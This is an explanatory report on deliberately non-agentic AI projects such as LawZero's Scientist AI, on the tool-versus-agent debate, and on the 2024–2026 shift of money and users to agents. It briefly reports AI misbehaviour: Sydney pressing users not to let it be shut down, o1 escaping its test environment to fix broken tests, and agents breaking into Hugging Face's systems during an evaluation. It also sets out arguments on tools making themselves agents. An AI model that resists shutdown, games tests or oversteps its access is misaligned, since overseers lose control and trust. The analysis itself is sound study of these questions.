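# Deliberately non-agentic AI projects of 2024–2026: funding, users, policy support and the competition from agents

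## What counts as a deliberate non-agentic bet?

AI systems differ in how much they do without a person. Some return a piece of information, such as a translation or a forecast, and a person decides what to do with it. Others, called agents, take a goal and work towards it themselves, opening files, running programs and sending messages until they finish or fail. The industry put much of its effort into agents between 2024 and 2026. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) described the leading companies as increasingly focused on agents that could handle almost any task a human can. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, found that agents had become more capable and reliable but still made basic errors that limited their usefulness.

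A few projects have deliberately built systems that only predict, explain or answer. The most prominent is Scientist AI, a proposed system from LawZero, the Montréal non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. At its centre is a model that explains the world and estimates probabilities, and its designers intend it to have no goals. Gwern had already argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems confined to giving information will lose to agents, because agents are more capable and more useful (the outcompetition prediction). A fair test of this prediction needs projects that decided against building an agent, and identifying them takes some care because the word "agent" is used loosely.

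### From a language model to an agent

Most of these systems start as a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable settings called weights. In pretraining, developers feed the network a huge body of text, and at each point it gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next. That is about 0.7 for a probability of one in two and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average penalty, which is lowest when the network's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, so the model learns to imitate its sources. Many of those sources are people pursuing goals, as LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* points out, so the model also picks up how goal-seeking people write.

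Reinforcement learning usually follows pretraining. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem or a piece of code, and a checker scores whether the answer matches or the tests pass. Training then makes the choices that led to high scores more probable. Pretraining compares the model's predictions with existing data, whereas this method scores the results of the model's own attempts and so favours whatever produces those results. LawZero cites a 2024 paper by Margaret Li and colleagues on the drawback, which is that the model moves away from predicting the full range of human text and towards behaving as a coherent agent. A related method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards the answers that human raters prefer. Developers use it to turn a raw pretrained model into a helpful chatbot.

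A model alone only maps an input to an output. A scaffold is the ordinary code around it, which calls the model repeatedly, gives it tools such as a search engine or a command line, or turns its outputs into actions. The simplest agent scaffold is a loop that gives the model a goal and a record of events so far, asks for the next action, carries it out and adds the result to the record. This can work even with a model not trained to act. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach a goal and carrying out the answers. Scaffolds can also restrain a model. A guardrail, for example, estimates the harm of a proposed output or action and blocks it if the estimate exceeds a set threshold.

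### Agents, tools, oracles and predictors

An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions in pursuit of a goal, with little human approval along the way. A tool AI returns information or a computation and leaves every action to a human. The contrast owes much to *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a 2012 essay by Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it. He also wrote out the difference as two short sets of instructions, which both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a data set. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for a person, including what the action would probably lead to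 and which other actions scored well. Karnofsky argued that programmers can stop at the summary wherever they can separate the calculation from the execution, and he thought that nearly all modern software allowed this.

The separation is less clear in a large neural network, because nobody wrote its calculations by hand. LawZero therefore distinguishes explicit agency, the loop in the scaffold's code, from implicit agency, which is goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified but that the model may have learned in training. Removing the loop would not remove any implicit agency.

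An oracle is a tool AI whose only output is answers to questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) used nearly the same definition in *Thinking inside the box*. Older writing often assumes that a more dangerous system produces the answers, though. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, treat an oracle as an agent whose makers have restricted it to answering questions, and say most such systems would have a motive to manipulate their readers. Karnofsky had already objected that a tool wants nothing, so it is not a confined agent. The word "oracle" describes only the form of a system's output, so it doesn't settle which view of the system is right.

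A predictor is a model trained to estimate how probable statements or events are, without being rewarded for the effects of its estimates. This condition matters because forecasts can change what they forecast. Suppose a widely read system gives a candidate a 90% chance of winning an election, and some of her opponent's supporters stay at home as a result. Rewarding the system when its published forecasts came true would reward influence as well as accuracy. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that an honest predictor can forecast the plans and deceptions of agents, and even the effects of its own answers, without choosing any answer for its effects. However, *Oracle AI*, a reference entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, lists goal-seeking and influence through predictions among the proposed dangers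 of predictors.

These categories overlap. "Tool" and "oracle" describe a system's output, while "predictor" describes what its training rewarded. A text-only chatbot is an oracle by its output but not a predictor, because raters' approval shaped its answers. A predictor can also become part of an agent, and Bengio and colleagues explicitly leave that use open in the 2026 paper.

### Agency as a matter of degree

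The definitions separate agentic from non-agentic systems, but agency is a matter of degree. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes agency as depending on three properties, each of which a system can have more or less of.

A system's affordances are the actions it can take. A scale can only display a weight, whereas a language model with internet access can send emails, query databases and run code.

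Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer some outcomes over others and to favour behaviour that leads to them. A chess engine has it because it prefers winning to losing. The overview gives a subtler example, a classifier, which is a model that sorts inputs into categories. With the logarithmic penalty used in pretraining, a classifier has no preference and learns how often each category occurs. It acquires a preference if its designers give one category double weight. If one scan in ten shows a tumour and nothing in the images helps to tell which, the ordinary classifier gives each scan a 10% probability of showing a tumour. If tumours count double, the penalty is lowest at (2 × 0.1) / (2 × 0.1 + 0.9), or about 18%, so the output leans towards the category the designers chose to favour.

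Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning: how efficiently a system acquires knowledge and uses it.

On this account, a system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three properties. Bengio and colleagues go further in the 2025 proposal, claiming that removing any one of them would be enough to mitigate most risks of losing control. Scientist AI is meant to limit affordances and goal-directedness while keeping intelligence. LawZero's researchers drew up this account to justify their own design. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) instead grades agency by the complexity of the goal, the complexity of the environment, adaptability and autonomy. Affordances are also hard to limit in practice. Bengio and colleagues concede that even a system sealed inside one computer has some, because its human operators read what it writes.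 The three-part account is useful for sorting projects because it separates the properties a builder can decide to hold back.

Four familiar kinds of system differ in their affordances, preferences and intelligence. A protein-structure predictor such as AlphaFold 3 can only take a description of some molecules and return the positions of their atoms. Its training compares its output with known structures, so it has little that resembles a preference. Its intelligence is deep but limited to one field.

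A plain chatbot has broad knowledge, but it can act only through what it writes to a person, though its words can persuade. Training on human feedback has also made it somewhat goal-directed. It remains a tool as long as the user carries out every action, and *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework* accordingly does not class ChatGPT on its own as agentic. That classification applies to the text-only version, but OpenAI also offers ChatGPT Agent, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists as an agent.

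Literature-search assistants, which find scientific papers and use them to answer questions with citations, are hard to classify. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework* uses a system that searches, filters and summarises a whole literature from one broad request as its example of an agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists OpenScholar, which answers scientific questions from published papers, as an agent. Yet these assistants only read, and Karnofsky had allowed that a tool could have a fixed, safe set of simple actions for collecting data. The most workable dividing line is who decides the steps. An assistant that runs a set search and summarises the results is a tool, while one that plans its own searches over dozens of steps is considerably more agentic, despite its narrow affordances and even if its only final output is a document.

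A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code ranks high on all three properties. It edits files and runs commands, its scaffold keeps it working towards the user's goal, and its underlying model has broad knowledge. Outcome-based reinforcement learning also suits programming unusually well, because software tests score the results automatically.

### The test for inclusion

A non-agentic bet is a project whose builders could realistically have built an agent, but rejected or limited that design in favor of a tool, oracle or predictor.

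A project counts as a deliberate non-agentic bet only if its makers could have built an agent instead, which rules out most software ever written. A spelling checker from 2005 took no actions of its own, but its makers did not have that option. By 2024, anyone building on a language model did, because the basic agent loop takes little code.

The evidence that builders chose not to make an agent comes from what they write and release. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio asked whether it was reasonable to make AI more and more agentic without understanding the potentially catastrophic consequences, and proposed a non-agentic design instead. Builders who only limit agency, by contrast, may allow some actions but require a person's approval before any that have effects outside the system. Narrow agents do not count as non-agentic. A self-driving car knows and can do little beyond driving, but it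 is still an agent because it acts without asking for approval. The 2025 proposal suggests that such narrow systems might nevertheless be safe enough to operate.

A project that began as a tool and later added agent features still counts, because the change is evidence about the pressure on non-agentic projects. A predictor also counts if its builders want to use it alongside other companies' agents. LawZero, for example, expects Scientist AI to provide guardrails for agents as well as contribute to science. As a guardrail, the predictor still only returns an estimate of harm, and the surrounding code uses that estimate to allow or block an action.

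### Why builders decline agency

Some builders choose non-agentic designs for safety. They think a capable agent might pursue goals nobody intended, and they accept limits on the product to avoid that. Examples include LawZero; Safeguarded AI, a programme of the United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA); and Cognitive Emulation, a plan by the London company Conjecture for systems whose reasoning people can follow.

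Others want reliability for professional users, who are accountable for mistakes. Elicit and Consensus, two assistants that answer research questions from published papers, serve such users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists fabricated information and misleading advice among the failures of current systems, and it describes agents as riskier because people have less chance to intervene before a failure causes harm. Errors also accumulate over a long task. If each step independently succeeds 95% of the time, a chain of twenty steps succeeds about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), whereas a person who checks each result can catch a mistake before the next step builds on it. A company can prefer cited answers for these reasons without having a view on catastrophe.

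The builders of some models gave up little by leaving out agency, because actions would add nothing to the task. Predicting a protein's shape is finished when the model outputs the coordinates, and Evo 2's task is finished when it has scored or generated a DNA sequence.

Only builders who decline to make their AI agentic for safety or reliability are betting against market pressure. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says that AI may not need to be agentic to reach superhuman performance, but expects economic and practical pressure to reduce human oversight and make systems more autonomous. A project that keeps human oversight resists that pressure, so comparing its funding, users, capability and policy support with those of agent products from the same period gives direct evidence about the prediction that agents will outcompete non-agentic systems. A popular protein model provides weaker evidence,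 because its users were not choosing between a tool and an agent for the same job. Specialised models still belong in the comparison because Gwern also expected agents to be better at inference itself.

The table groups the projects by their main motive. Scientist AI is unrelated to The AI Scientist-v2, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists as an agent.

| Project | Builder | Start | Main motive | Form of output |
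|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | LawZero | 2025 | Safety | Probabilities that statements are true, with explanations |
| Safeguarded AI | Research teams funded by ARIA | 2024 | Safety | Checkable safety guarantees for what another AI system proposes |
| Cognitive Emulation | Conjecture | 2023 | Safety | Reasoning in steps that people can follow |
| Elicit | Elicit, begun at the non-profit Ought | 2023, as a separate company | Reliability | Summaries and tables of evidence, with citations |
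| Consensus | Consensus | 2022 | Reliability | Answers to research questions, with citations |
| AlphaFold 3 | Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs | 2024 | Task needs no actions | Three-dimensional structures of molecules |
| Evo 2 | Arc Institute and partners | 2025 | Task needs no actions | Scores for DNA sequences, and new sequences |

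## Why were tools predicted to lose to agents?

The prediction grew out of Karnofsky's 2012 explanation of why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its researchers wanted to work out how to give a very powerful AI goals compatible with what people want. They assumed that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way, would have a goal and would reshape the world to achieve it. Karnofsky objected that an AGI might instead be a tool, and much of the case against tools is a response to that objection.

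### Karnofsky's case for tool AI

Karnofsky thought a tool should be "our default picture of how AGI will work" because software had overtaken people in one field after another while still running mostly as a tool. He also suspected, with less confidence, that intelligence always involves listing and scoring possible actions before carrying any out, so programmers could build an AGI that stops before acting, as they could with ordinary software.

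He expected such a tool to be extremely useful as well as safer. People could inspect its reasoning without fearing deliberate deception, and they could use it to test a proposed goal before giving that goal to an agent.

Some of the people Karnofsky had spoken to expected AGI to come from a program that rewrites its own code, and thought this would inevitably produce an agent. Karnofsky replied that a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and become a better tool. Others pointed out that a tool needs data and that collecting data is itself an action. He answered that the tool could explain what data it needed and why, and people could then stop reviewing particular steps once those steps had proved reliable. This is sensible engineering, but removing reviews in this way can also gradually turn a tool into an agent.

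The objection closest to the prediction that tools would lose to agents was that developers would choose agents to gain power before their rivals did. Karnofsky did not try to refute it. He said that a programmer who ignored ordinary caution to win a race would also ignore the institute's safety theory, so the right response was security measures to stop people launching unsafe agents. His essay argues that tools are feasible and safer, but gives little reason to think they would win a competition.

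Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, replied that tool AI is not trivial to build and is not obviously how AGI should or will develop, according to a summary in *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (West, 2023). He had claimed earlier, in a passage Karnofsky quotes, that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think, for example when it plans what to learn. Karnofsky found this claim vague, and Gwern later gave a detailed version of it.

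### Armstrong's argument about plans

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Thinking inside the box*, gave a much shorter argument in *Tools want to become agents*. Someone might ask a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the money, energy and influence they have. A good plan makes the most of the available resources, including the tool itself, which may be better at the job than anything else the person has. So for almost any goal, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and this becomes more true as the tool gets smarter.

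A charity might ask how to raise the most money with five staff and a small budget. If the system giving the advice writes better appeals than the staff and can answer thousands of donors at once, it could correctly answer that the charity should let it run the campaign. Armstrong adds that the plan could be less explicit, such as a complicated scheme that creates an agent as a side effect, or one that leads people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

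In the discussion under the post, one reader argued that tools are passive by default, so telling a tool to do some finite thing and stop gives it no reason to create an agent that carries on. Someone replied that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, and the plan can still be to build an agent. Another participant asked how anyone would keep people from making a tool more agentic when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". This version of the argument doesn't require the tool to scheme or people to decide at any single moment to build an agent, and it fits ordinary software development better than Armstrong's version.

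Armstrong's argument applies only to systems that make open-ended plans and can include themselves among the resources, so it doesn't cover a model that predicts protein shapes. It also requires a person to accept the plan. One reply in the discussion conceded that the claim certainly holds in a toy example and that finding out how far it generalises would be a much longer project.

### The cost of a human in the loop

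The "want" in the title of Gwern's essay "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs" is a figure of speech for pressure on the people who build and buy tools. The essay makes one argument about economics and another about intelligence.

The economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule about speeding up one part of a process. If a person accounts for a share *h* of the total time, making the machine's part infinitely fast speeds up the whole by a factor of at most 1/*h*. Gwern applies this to high-frequency trading, in which programs place orders within tiny fractions of a second. If a human overseer causes half the delay in each decision, improving the program can at most double the overall speed. As the machine gets faster, the person's share of the time grows, and so does the gain from removing the person. Gwern finds the disastrous losses at the trading firm Knight Capital unsurprising because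 no profitable firm in that business could keep many humans in its decision loops, so people struggled to intervene when something went wrong.

People who check a program's choices can also end up making the results worse. Gwern describes how this happened in advanced chess, where players compete with the help of a chess program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players who were not grandmasters let the program do most of the playing and picked among its suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, and the human role shrank largely to preparing openings.

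Gwern thinks a shortage of pilots and the pace of operations are reducing human control to a formality in the United States drone programme. He says that by 2019 Pentagon papers were discussing autonomous weapons whose actions people would audit only afterwards.

His clearest commercial case is YouTube, which moved from predicting the next video a viewer would watch to a reinforcement learning method called REINFORCE. In a 2019 talk, the lead researcher described it as the largest single launch improvement in two years. The gain came from accounting for how each recommendation would affect later viewing. "We can really lead the users toward a different state," the researcher said. YouTube had a clear commercial reason to prefer this to prediction, but that doesn't show whether viewers were better off.

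Gwern argues that people want results and accept advice as a substitute. People who ask for directions, for example, would rather arrive without having to drive. He allows that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop adoption of agents, and he expects customers to prefer agents only if the agents are not considerably worse than tools.

Results in chess, trading and video recommendation can be measured quickly, as wins, profits or minutes watched, so an operator who removes the human soon finds out whether it helped. There is no such quick measure in work where mistakes take years to appear or where people disagree about what counts as a mistake, so these examples are weaker evidence about medicine or policy advice.

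### A worked example of approval

In a hypothetical example, an AI system performs a task in 40 steps of 15 seconds each, or 10 minutes in all. If a person takes 60 seconds to approve each step, the review adds 40 minutes and brings the total to 50. At $90 an hour, the review costs $60. A competitor who skips it finishes in a fifth of the time and saves the $60.

Suppose each step has an independent 1% chance of a harmful error. The chance of at least one error in the 40 steps is then 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. If the $60 review catches every error, it is worth paying for when an error would cost more than $60 / 0.33, or about $180. A clumsy sentence in an internal memo costs less than this, but a payment to the wrong account could cost far more.

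The calculation treats the 40-minute delay as free and counts several errors in one task as a single loss. Changing the other assumptions moves the break-even point a long way:

| Case | Cost of review | Chance of a harmful error without review | Chance with review | Review pays if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of all 40 steps | $60 | 33% | 0% | $180 |
| Same, but 0.1% risk per step | $60 | 3.9% | 0% | $1,530 |
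| Same as the first case, but the reviewer misses half the errors | $60 | 33% | 18% | $400 |
| Approval of only four steps, which carry all the risk | $6 | 33% | 0% | $18 |

Better models weaken the case for approval. When the error rate falls by a factor of ten, review is worth paying for only if an error would cost more than about $1,500. Faster models also weaken it. At 1.5 seconds a step, the task would take one minute without approval and 41 minutes with it. Gwern also expects people to check a system less carefully the more they trust it, which would bring real reviewers closer to the case in which half the errors get through.

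Tools should therefore survive where an error is serious and hard to reverse, and a competent person can spot it much faster than they could do the work themselves. They should also survive where something other than the AI limits the speed of the work. In Gwern's example of a tool that picks out promising drugs, doctors still have to run the trials, and an hour spent reviewing the candidates adds little to a trial that lasts years. Agents should take over where mistakes are easy to find and undo, as in much programming, or where delay itself loses money, as in trading.

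Tools are hardest to defend in the case with four approvals. If all the danger lies in a few steps, such as sending a message, spending money or deleting a file, an agent can ask permission for those and do the rest alone, which cuts the review from 40 minutes to four. A tool that leaves every action to its user then has to compete with an agent that is much faster and nearly as well supervised. Asking permission for only the risky steps works only if someone can identify them in advance, which is easier for a bank transfer than for a long research project, where unnoticed early mistakes affect everything that follows.

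### Why choosing might make a system smarter

Gwern argues that agents will also give better answers than tools, because acting improves both learning and inference. If so, slow tools could not keep a market by giving the best answers.

Gwern begins with a short proof. An agent can choose to take no action except giving an answer, in which case it behaves like a tool. It can also take other actions when they help, so the best agent is never worse than the best tool. Gwern adds two conditions. The agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting, and it must operate long enough to make up for the reward it loses while exploring. These conditions matter a good deal in practice because the proof compares the best possible systems. Real builders have limited budgets, so computation used to teach a model to act is not available for teaching it to predict.

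The rest of the argument depends on a very broad meaning of "action", which includes choices a program makes inside its own calculations. A network can concentrate on the relevant parts of an input, a technique called attention, or spend longer on hard questions than on easy ones. During training, a system can select the examples it will learn most from. Another system can search for a better network design than a human engineer would choose. Outside its own calculations, a system can run experiments in the world and use the results.

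A learner that chooses its own training examples, a method called active learning, can need far fewer of them. Suppose an unknown number between 0 and 1 separates two categories, and the learner must locate it to within 0.001. With randomly chosen examples it needs roughly 1,000 labels, because few of them fall near the boundary. If it chooses its own examples, it can get the label for the midpoint, discard the half that cannot contain the boundary and repeat. Ten labels are enough, because halving the interval ten times divides it by 1,024. Gwern cites a 2010 survey by Settles for the general result, that the number of examples grows with log(1/*ε*) instead of 1/*ε*, where *ε* is the allowed error. He notes that it comes from a toy problem.

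Choosing also exposes a system to situations that existing data leave out. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in a collection of human games. Gwern says that it then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself, because it could explore positions that no human game contained. Programs trained only on human games can respond badly to some very poor strategies that people never play. The problem is more extreme for a robot arm, whose random movements would almost never grip an object. A fixed record of those movements would contain no successes to learn from, but a system that tries a movement, sees the result and adjusts can learn to grip in stages.

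Gwern acknowledges that agents are harder to build, can need far more computation to train and sometimes use data less efficiently. But he argues that they eventually perform better than tools, and that the gap probably widens as hardware improves and tasks become harder.

But many of his examples are compatible with a tool. Attention is a standard part of the language models behind chatbots that only answer questions. AlphaGo played against itself during training, and the finished program could have displayed its preferred move for a person to play or ignore. Judged by its output, it would then have been a tool, but it would not have been a predictor, because its training rewarded it for winning. The evidence from self-play therefore counts more against designs like LawZero's, which avoid rewards for outcomes, than against tools in general.

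Experiments in the world require someone to act, but a person can carry out the ones a tool recommends, as Karnofsky proposed for data collection. The tool then gets the same information later. How much the delay matters depends on the field. A software experiment may finish in seconds, so waiting for a human could cut the number of trials a hundredfold, while a crop trial takes a season whether a person or an agent orders it. To that extent, the argument about intelligence is really about the delay caused by human approval.

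### Barak's forklift and the verdicts of 2023

In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak instead compared a model trained to continue text to a forklift. He could never outlift the strength athlete Olga Liashchuk on his own, but he could with a forklift. Strength, measured by what it achieves, then belongs to the driver and machine together, and Barak suggested treating intelligence the same way. The model's driver, who supplies the goal, can be a person or another AI.

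On this view, tools and agents specialise. Developers spend the vast majority of a model's computation on predicting existing text, because the model can learn from every token without waiting for the result of an action. A comparatively small amount of further training, or just a prompt, then turns the model into an agent. Most of the agent's intelligence comes from the non-agentic training.

Barak's account challenges Gwern's argument about intelligence, since it implies that a system can learn most of what it knows without acting. It doesn't refute the economic argument, because Barak accepts that people will build useful agents and does not claim that tools alone would bring the same economic benefits. A customer who buys an agent pays for both the predictive model and the system that acts on its predictions, so agents could earn most of the revenue even if most of their ability came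 from prediction. Barak's estimate also describes the models of early 2023. As developers put more computation into outcome-based reinforcement learning, they can credit less of an agent's ability to prediction.

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) challenges the economic argument more directly. Gwern lists it as arguing that tools for narrow fields will win economically despite the benefits of agency.

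In April 2023 West asked on the Effective Altruism Forum whether anyone could yet say who had been right. GPT-4, then a month old, fitted neither side's expectations well. JP Addison thought both had been "fairly wrong". A single model could do far more kinds of work than supporters of tools had predicted, yet it was extremely non-agentic, and he had expected such general ability to require agency. After rereading Karnofsky, he decided that the narrower claim, that AI need not be an agent, had described 2023 quite well, though he still expected agents to arrive.

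Others in West's discussion disputed the premise. Habryka pointed out that the models were predicting humans, who are fairly agentic, and that Microsoft's chatbot Sydney had tried to persuade users not to let anyone shut it down. RobertM thought the distinction made little difference to safety, because a plan good enough to steer events is dangerous whether or not the system that wrote it can act. In an answer to the LessWrong version of the question, *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, another reader credited Karnofsky with foreseeing generative AI but wrote that Gwern's prediction "seems to be winning out", since developers were rushing to turn the new models into agents.

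Daniel Kokotajlo made the most specific prediction. He said he would count himself very wrong if, five years later, in April 2028, the most general systems were still basically autocomplete, unable to take long series of actions without people or to keep learning as they worked, and if this had nothing to do with a coordinated effort to slow down. Coding agents such as Claude Code already take long series of actions, so the autocomplete outcome has not come about. The condition about coordination matters because a scarcity of agents would be little evidence about market pressure if governments or companies had agreed not to build them.

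A later restatement, *Aren't AIs just tools?*, says that AI companies are building agents because users want them and investors are excited about them. It also claims that models tend to become more driven and agent-like as developers train them to be more effective, whatever the developers intend. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix broken tests.

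### Four claims to test

The prediction that agents will outcompete tools combines four claims: agents will become more capable than tools, agents will take most of the revenue, tools will acquire agency over time, and voluntary restraint will not last. Any one of these could be false even if the others are true. For instance, agents might be more capable but sell poorly because customers don't trust them, or they might dominate a growing market in which a few tools also prosper.

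The capabilities of tools and agents should be compared on work that both can do, since an agent will be better at booking a flight than a system that cannot book anything. Gwern's stronger claim is that agents are also better at inference. Evidence against it would be tools or predictors that equal or beat agents at answering scientific questions, forecasting events or predicting molecular structures, at a similar cost. The underlying models should also be of similar quality. Otherwise, a well-funded agent may win because it has a better model, not because it is free to act.

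The revenue claim would fail if customers still spent most of their money on products that leave the actions to them after reliable agents for the same work had gone on sale. When one subscription covers both a chatbot and an agent, it is hard to tell from revenue which one people are paying for, so usage figures are more informative. Fast growth in agent sales would support the prediction but not settle it, because a small market can grow quickly and remain small.

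Whether tools become agents depends on how strictly one defines agency. Gwern calls Google Maps, Karnofsky's standard example of a tool, a "secret agent" because Google constantly tests changes on its users to increase traffic and advertising revenue. By that standard almost any commercial website is an agent, and no evidence could count against the claim that tools become agents. Under a stricter definition, a tool becomes an agent only when it starts choosing its own steps or acting without approval. It would then be evidence against Gwern if tools remained non-agentic through several generations of better models, even though their makers could easily have added agent features. It would also be evidence against him if companies added such features and later removed them because customers did better without them.

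The claim about restraint is the hardest to test, because the test requires a builder that loses money or users by voluntarily refusing to sell an agent. This excludes protein models, research groups with no product and therefore no customers to lose, and builders legally banned from selling agents. Evidence against the claim would be a builder that could sell an agent, sees its rivals do so, and keeps refusing for years despite its losses, while still producing competitive work. A builder that refuses until it runs out of money would support the prediction, as would one that survives by starting to sell agents.

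## How far did money and users move to agents?

In mid-2024, the best-known AI products left nearly every action to their users. By mid-2026, the leading companies were selling systems that edit files, operate other software and work for hours without supervision. Anthropic, one of the largest, had gone public with much of its revenue coming from programming. The move to agents went furthest in programming. In other fields, the evidence on how people use AI and what firms gain from it is much more mixed.

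### From long answers to delegated work

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. The model could try one approach to a mathematics problem, detect a mistake without the user's help and start again. When used in a chat window, it still only answered questions.

Browsing agents could also take actions for the user. In October 2024 Anthropic showed a model operating a computer by reading screenshots, moving the mouse and typing. OpenAI's Operator did the same inside a web browser from January 2025. A user could ask it to order groceries, and it would find the site, fill the basket and hand control back for the login and the payment. A month later OpenAI added deep research, which spent up to half an hour searching and reading the web before it wrote a report with citations.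 Some dedicated research assistants also adopted this approach.

Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in the same month. Programmers already had tools that suggested the next line of code, but Claude Code could take a request, plan the change, edit the files, run the tests and fix whatever failed. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, quotes Anthropic's claim that the product "shifted the market's understanding of what an AI system could do". Anthropic had a reason to promote the product because it was selling shares, but its rivals did release their own coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex.

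In July 2025 OpenAI combined Operator and deep research into ChatGPT Agent, which gave one model a browser, a command line and a virtual computer. The agent works alone for most of a task but needs the user's approval before consequential steps such as purchases. This is very close to the kind of product that is hardest for non-agentic tools to compete with.

Agents for office work came next. In January 2026 Anthropic released Claude Cowork, which Rijo describes as reading files, moving between applications and carrying out multi-step tasks while hiding the underlying code from the user. Anthropic says people adopted it faster than they had Claude Code at the same stage. In September 2026 the company began merging Cowork with its ordinary chat application, so that users can ask a simple question and delegate a task in the same conversation.

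By then Anthropic had handed much of its engineering to agents. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, the company uses Claude to run experiments, prepare training data, automate safety audits, and write and review code, and its staff can direct several agents at once. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that Anthropic doesn't define a contribution or disclose how much of this code goes into use without human changes. The company also admits that no outside party has verified several of its operating figures. Engineers still direct and review the work, so the 90% figure measures Claude's share of the typing better than its share of the decisions. Greater autonomy also caused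 problems, as in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation.

### How long a task can an agent finish?

The most widely cited measure of this progress comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then puts each model in an agent scaffold, has it attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses one half. The curve has the form

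p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With *b* equal to 1, a model with a two-hour horizon would complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not running time. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in ten minutes, or work on it all night and fail.

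| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Released February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Released November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Evaluated March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Two months later METR corrected its modelling, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The correction changes the individual figures more than the trend. The larger problem, which METR warns about in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), is that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable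 with its current tasks. The series therefore cannot show how much better the agents of late 2026 are than those of the spring.

A 50% success rate is also far below what most employers would accept from an unsupervised worker. On the illustrative curve above, a model with a 16-hour horizon would reach 80% only on tasks of four hours or less, and 95% only on tasks of about 50 minutes. METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can usually score, while much office work has neither.

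METR's measurements show that agents became much more capable. They don't show that agents are more capable than tools, because METR gives every model the means to act and doesn't compare the agent with a person who uses the same model for advice. Some of the growth in the time horizon must come from better underlying models, which would also improve tools.

### Revenue and investment

OpenAI has the longer commercial record, but its revenue figures are weaker evidence of a move to agents. *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026) gives annualised revenue of $6 billion for 2024 and more than $20 billion for 2025. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, September 2026) puts the figure at about $70 billion, but it relies on unnamed sources, and reports from the previous month had said only that the figure was above $40 billion. None of these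 totals separates Codex or ChatGPT Agent from ordinary use of ChatGPT.

Anthropic's accounts are much more detailed because it had to publish them to sell shares. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October 2026 and listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November. American rules require audited annual accounts in such a filing, so its revenue figures for 2023 to 2025 are more reliable than any from a private AI company. The quarterly figures for 2026 are unaudited (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The annual figures below come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. The figure for the first quarter of 2026 is the half-year total minus the second-quarter figure.

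| Period | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | −$551 million |
| 2024 | $386 million | −$2,980 million |
| 2025 | $4,585 million | −$8,060 million |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4,731 million | −$1,667 million |
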